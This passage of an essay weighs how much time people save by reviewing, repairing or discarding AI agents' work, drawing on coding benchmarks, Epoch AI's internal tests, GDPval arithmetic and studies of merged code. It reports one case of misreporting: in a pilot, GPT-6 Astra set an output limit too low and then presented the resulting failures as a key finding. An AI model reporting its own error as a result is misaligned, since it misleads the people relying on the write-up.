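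A maintainer who noticed this could probably fix it in a few minutes, so the change has a high continuation value for them even though it scores zero. A change that the maintainer would have to rewrite completely also scores zero. A contributor new to the project might not notice the problem.

### Code that passes its tests

In August 2025, the nonprofit evaluator METR compared these standards by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The model's changes passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none was ready to merge. METR estimated that the passing changes needed another 20 to 30 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer would take for the whole task. These changes were therefore unusable as submitted, but could have saved a developer up to two-thirds of the work, less the time needed to review them.

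Eighteen tasks and one old model are limited evidence about agents today. In a larger study in early 2026, METR asked maintainers to review agent-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, and they would have rejected about half. They also rejected about a third of the original human-written changes, which the projects had merged, so some of the rejections reflect differences between reviewers rather than bad work by the agents.

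Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the acceptance standard stricter in October. It has larger tasks, 43% more blockers and more emphasis on what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, if the instructions mention a bug in one part of the program, the agent should also fix the same bug in a parallel part.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
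| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in a comparison by its developer, Anthropic. These scores slightly understate how often a maintainer could merge the change, because a change that clears every blocker can still lose points for style.

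The gap between the best models and the rest grew much wider in the new version, but several things changed at once, so thoroughness may not be the main reason. A longer list of blockers widens the gap by itself. If a model clears each blocker 95% of the time, independently, it clears all the blockers on a list of ten 60% of the time and on a list of fourteen 49% of the time. At 90% per blocker, the rate falls from 35% to 23%, a much larger proportional loss.

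The standard may also be higher than the one maintainers normally apply. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, often because closer checking turned up edge cases. Maintainers wrote the criteria but don't read each agent's change. Programs and a language model apply the criteria, so the score is a prediction of whether maintainers would accept the change. Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them, which makes the prediction hard for others to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an independent research group's review of the earlier version, gave the verdict "Not enough info".

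### When the graders would have used the work

Epoch AI has also tested agents on its own work, where the graders know what they would have accepted from a colleague. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of those tasks if a person had submitted it.

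They warn against reading 65% as two-thirds of the way to automation, since the requirements that models meet may be the easy ones. The mistakes also differ in how hard they are to catch. Fable 5.1 made a chart so crowded that a designer could see the problem at a glance. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the write-up might well have believed it, and correcting it would mean rerunning the experiment.

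*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November round, in which again none of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general benchmarks. But when analyzing a data center, two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor. If an employee normally checks a contractor's work before anyone relies on it, that lower standard could be enough for an agent whose work is checked the same way.

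The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so an agent's approval of its own draft is a poor substitute for a reviewer's, at least on tasks like these.

Agents are already good enough at basic chart-making. Epoch dropped this task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. By contrast, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so anyone reviewing such a draft spends time without saving any.

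The Remote Labor Index applies a similar test to freelance work. It counts a project as a success only if human evaluators judge the agent's result at least as good as the paid professional's. When the index was released in 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports later results of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Better models and better supporting software both contributed to the increase.

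A result that is nearly as good as the professional's still counts as a failure there, so the index doesn't show how much a professional could save by starting from the agent's version. More detailed criteria would help. The freelancing company Upwork had experts write 5 to 20 criteria for each of 322 jobs, sorted into critical, important and optional, plus pitfalls to avoid. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You* explains that no job counted as complete if it failed a critical criterion. A person who takes over a failed job has a list of what is missing, but still has to find out how long each item will take.

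### Try, then repair

OpenAI estimated that time for GDPval, a benchmark it released in 2025 with tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals compared the models' work with work by other professionals, without knowing which was which. The paper, by Patwardhan and colleagues, then asks how long a task takes if a person lets the model try, reviews the result and takes over when it isn't good enough. Leaving out the model's own running time, which is short,

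expected time = review time + chance of failure × repair time

Suppose the agent fails 40% of the time. An expert who would need 60 minutes to do the task alone can review the agent's work in 10 minutes and repair a failure in 40. A newcomer who would need 90 minutes alone takes 40 minutes to review the work and 150 to repair a failure, because they first have to understand an approach they didn't choose.

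| What the person does | Expert | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task alone | 60 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Reviews the agent's work and repairs failures | 10 + 0.4 × 40 = 26 | 40 + 0.4 × 150 = 100 |
| Reviews it and starts again after a failure | 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 34 | 40 + 0.4 × 90 = 76 |
| Requests new attempts until one is good enough | 10 / 0.6 = 17 | 40 / 0.6 = 67 |

The agent's work saves the expert more than half an hour, but with it the task takes the newcomer ten minutes longer. Repairing the agent's failures is worthwhile for the newcomer only if the agent fails less than a third of the time.

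But the newcomer doesn't have to repair anything. Discarding the failures and starting again takes 76 minutes on average, less than working alone takes. In its own calculation, OpenAI assumes a full restart after every failure. The newcomer in the second row loses time by spending 150 minutes on a repair when a fresh start would take 90. People can easily make this mistake because they seldom know at the outset how long a repair will take. Sometimes they also can't start over, for example if the agent has already sent messages to customers or changed a shared database.

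The last row looks best but is the least reliable, because it assumes that every new attempt has the same 60% chance of success. If the agent always succeeds on some tasks and never on others, retrying the failed tasks only adds reviewing work.

In OpenAI's data, a professional took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review one. Models produced their results roughly 100 times faster than the professionals, but with review and restarts included, using GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 times as fast, or 1.39 times with repeated attempts. Newer models fail less often, but even one that never failed would make this work only 3.7 times as fast (404 / 109) if somebody still spent 109 minutes checking each result, so once failures are rare, quicker review saves more time than a better agent.

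### Failures the reviewer misses

These figures assume that the reviewer catches every failure. Suppose instead that the expert misses 5% of failures and the newcomer 30%, and that each missed failure later costs 300 minutes. With f for the chance of failure and m for the share missed,

expected time = review time + f × (1 − m) × repair time + f × m × later cost

The expert's average rises from 26 minutes to 31. The newcomer's rises from 100 to 118, or from 76 to 101 if the newcomer starts over after each failure they catch. Starting over is no longer faster than working alone, unless the newcomer's own unnoticed mistakes would add more than 11 minutes per task.

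Requesting new attempts makes this problem worse, because each one gives the reviewer another chance to accept bad work. With a single attempt, the newcomer accepts bad work on 12% of tasks (0.4 × 0.3). If they keep requesting attempts until they accept one, that rises to about 17% (0.12 / 0.72).

Failures can also differ widely in their later consequences, which an average doesn't show. Graders rated nearly half of a sample of GPT-5's failures on GDPval acceptable but below standard, and about 3% catastrophic. A reviewer can let most of the mildest failures through with little harm, but a single catastrophic one can cancel out all the time saved. How long a person should spend on review therefore depends on what could go wrong as well as how often it does.

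### Interruptions and questions

Usage records show how people divide this work outside experiments. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyzed the use of its coding agent, Claude Code. Experienced users let the agent act without approving each action in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5%, so more frequent interruptions don't necessarily mean that users trust the agent less.

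Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. Someone who approves each command can refuse a bad one, so they have less reason to interrupt. The interruption rate is therefore a poor measure of how often the agent runs into trouble unless we also know how the person was supervising it.

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. A question returns control to the person before the agent has committed to one approach, much as early deferral does in the theory. But the records don't show how many of these questions were necessary, and an agent can raise its count by asking about things it could have looked up.

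A broader definition gives a much higher figure. *SWE-chat*, a 2026 collection of about 6,000 coding sessions by Baumann and colleagues, counts corrections and reports of failure as well as interruptions, and found that users pushed back in 44% of turns. Only 44% of the code agents wrote ended up in users' saved changes. Some of the rest was probably still useful, since a rejected first version can help a person work out what they want.

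### Code changes that people revise or abandon

Public repositories show what happens when the finisher is a project's maintainer. *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, a 2025 study by Watanabe and colleagues, examined 567 changes that developers made with Claude Code and proposed to 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of similar changes written by people. Of the merged changes, 54.9% were accepted without further modification, so 46% of all the proposals were merged as they were, 38% after revision, and 16% not at all. The revisions often fixed bugs, improved documentation or brought the code into line with the project's conventions.

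Maintainers ask human contributors for changes too, so an agent's work can need revision and still be good. Poor work can also be merged, especially in small projects where the person who ran the agent may also approve the result.

Studies of far larger collections had similar results. Li, Zhang and Hassan collected 456,000 proposals by five coding agents for *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering 3.0* (2025) and found that projects accepted agents' proposals less often than people's. Ehsani and colleagues examined about 33,000 agent proposals for *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) and found that the unmerged ones tended to be larger, touch more files and fail the project's automatic checks.

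Some of those proposals failed for reasons that had little to do with the code. They duplicated other work, added a feature nobody wanted or never got a proper review. A change that no maintainer has time to read has no one to finish it, so the project gains nothing from it, however good it is. Agents can make this worse by producing proposals faster than maintainers can review them.

### What people choose to delegate

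The merge rate of 84% doesn't contradict the much lower scores on FrontierCode. The developers in Watanabe and colleagues' study often used the agent for refactoring, documentation and tests, and they could fix or discard its work before proposing any changes. Benchmark tasks are selected differently. The creators of APEX-Agents, which covers work by bankers, consultants and lawyers, used language models to make the tasks harder, and Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* finds it unclear how much this made them differ from ordinary work.

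People's choice of which tasks to give an agent can even make a better agent look worse. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and people give it four easy tasks for every hard one. Its overall success rate is 84%. A new version does better on both, succeeding on 97% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, so people give it as many hard tasks as easy ones. Its overall success rate is only 78.5%.

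Records of interruptions also don't show what the agent would have done if the person hadn't stepped in. It might have noticed its own mistake, or it might have deleted the wrong files. To find out, somebody would have to copy the work at that moment and let the agent continue with one copy and the person with the other, as Liu and Qian did with their two versions of a model.

People don't judge very well how much time AI saves them. In early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks in projects that 16 experienced developers knew well. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI and accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, but afterwards still believed it had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, and METR began a new trial later that year. In that trial, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't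 want to do them without AI, so the trial probably left out the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time.
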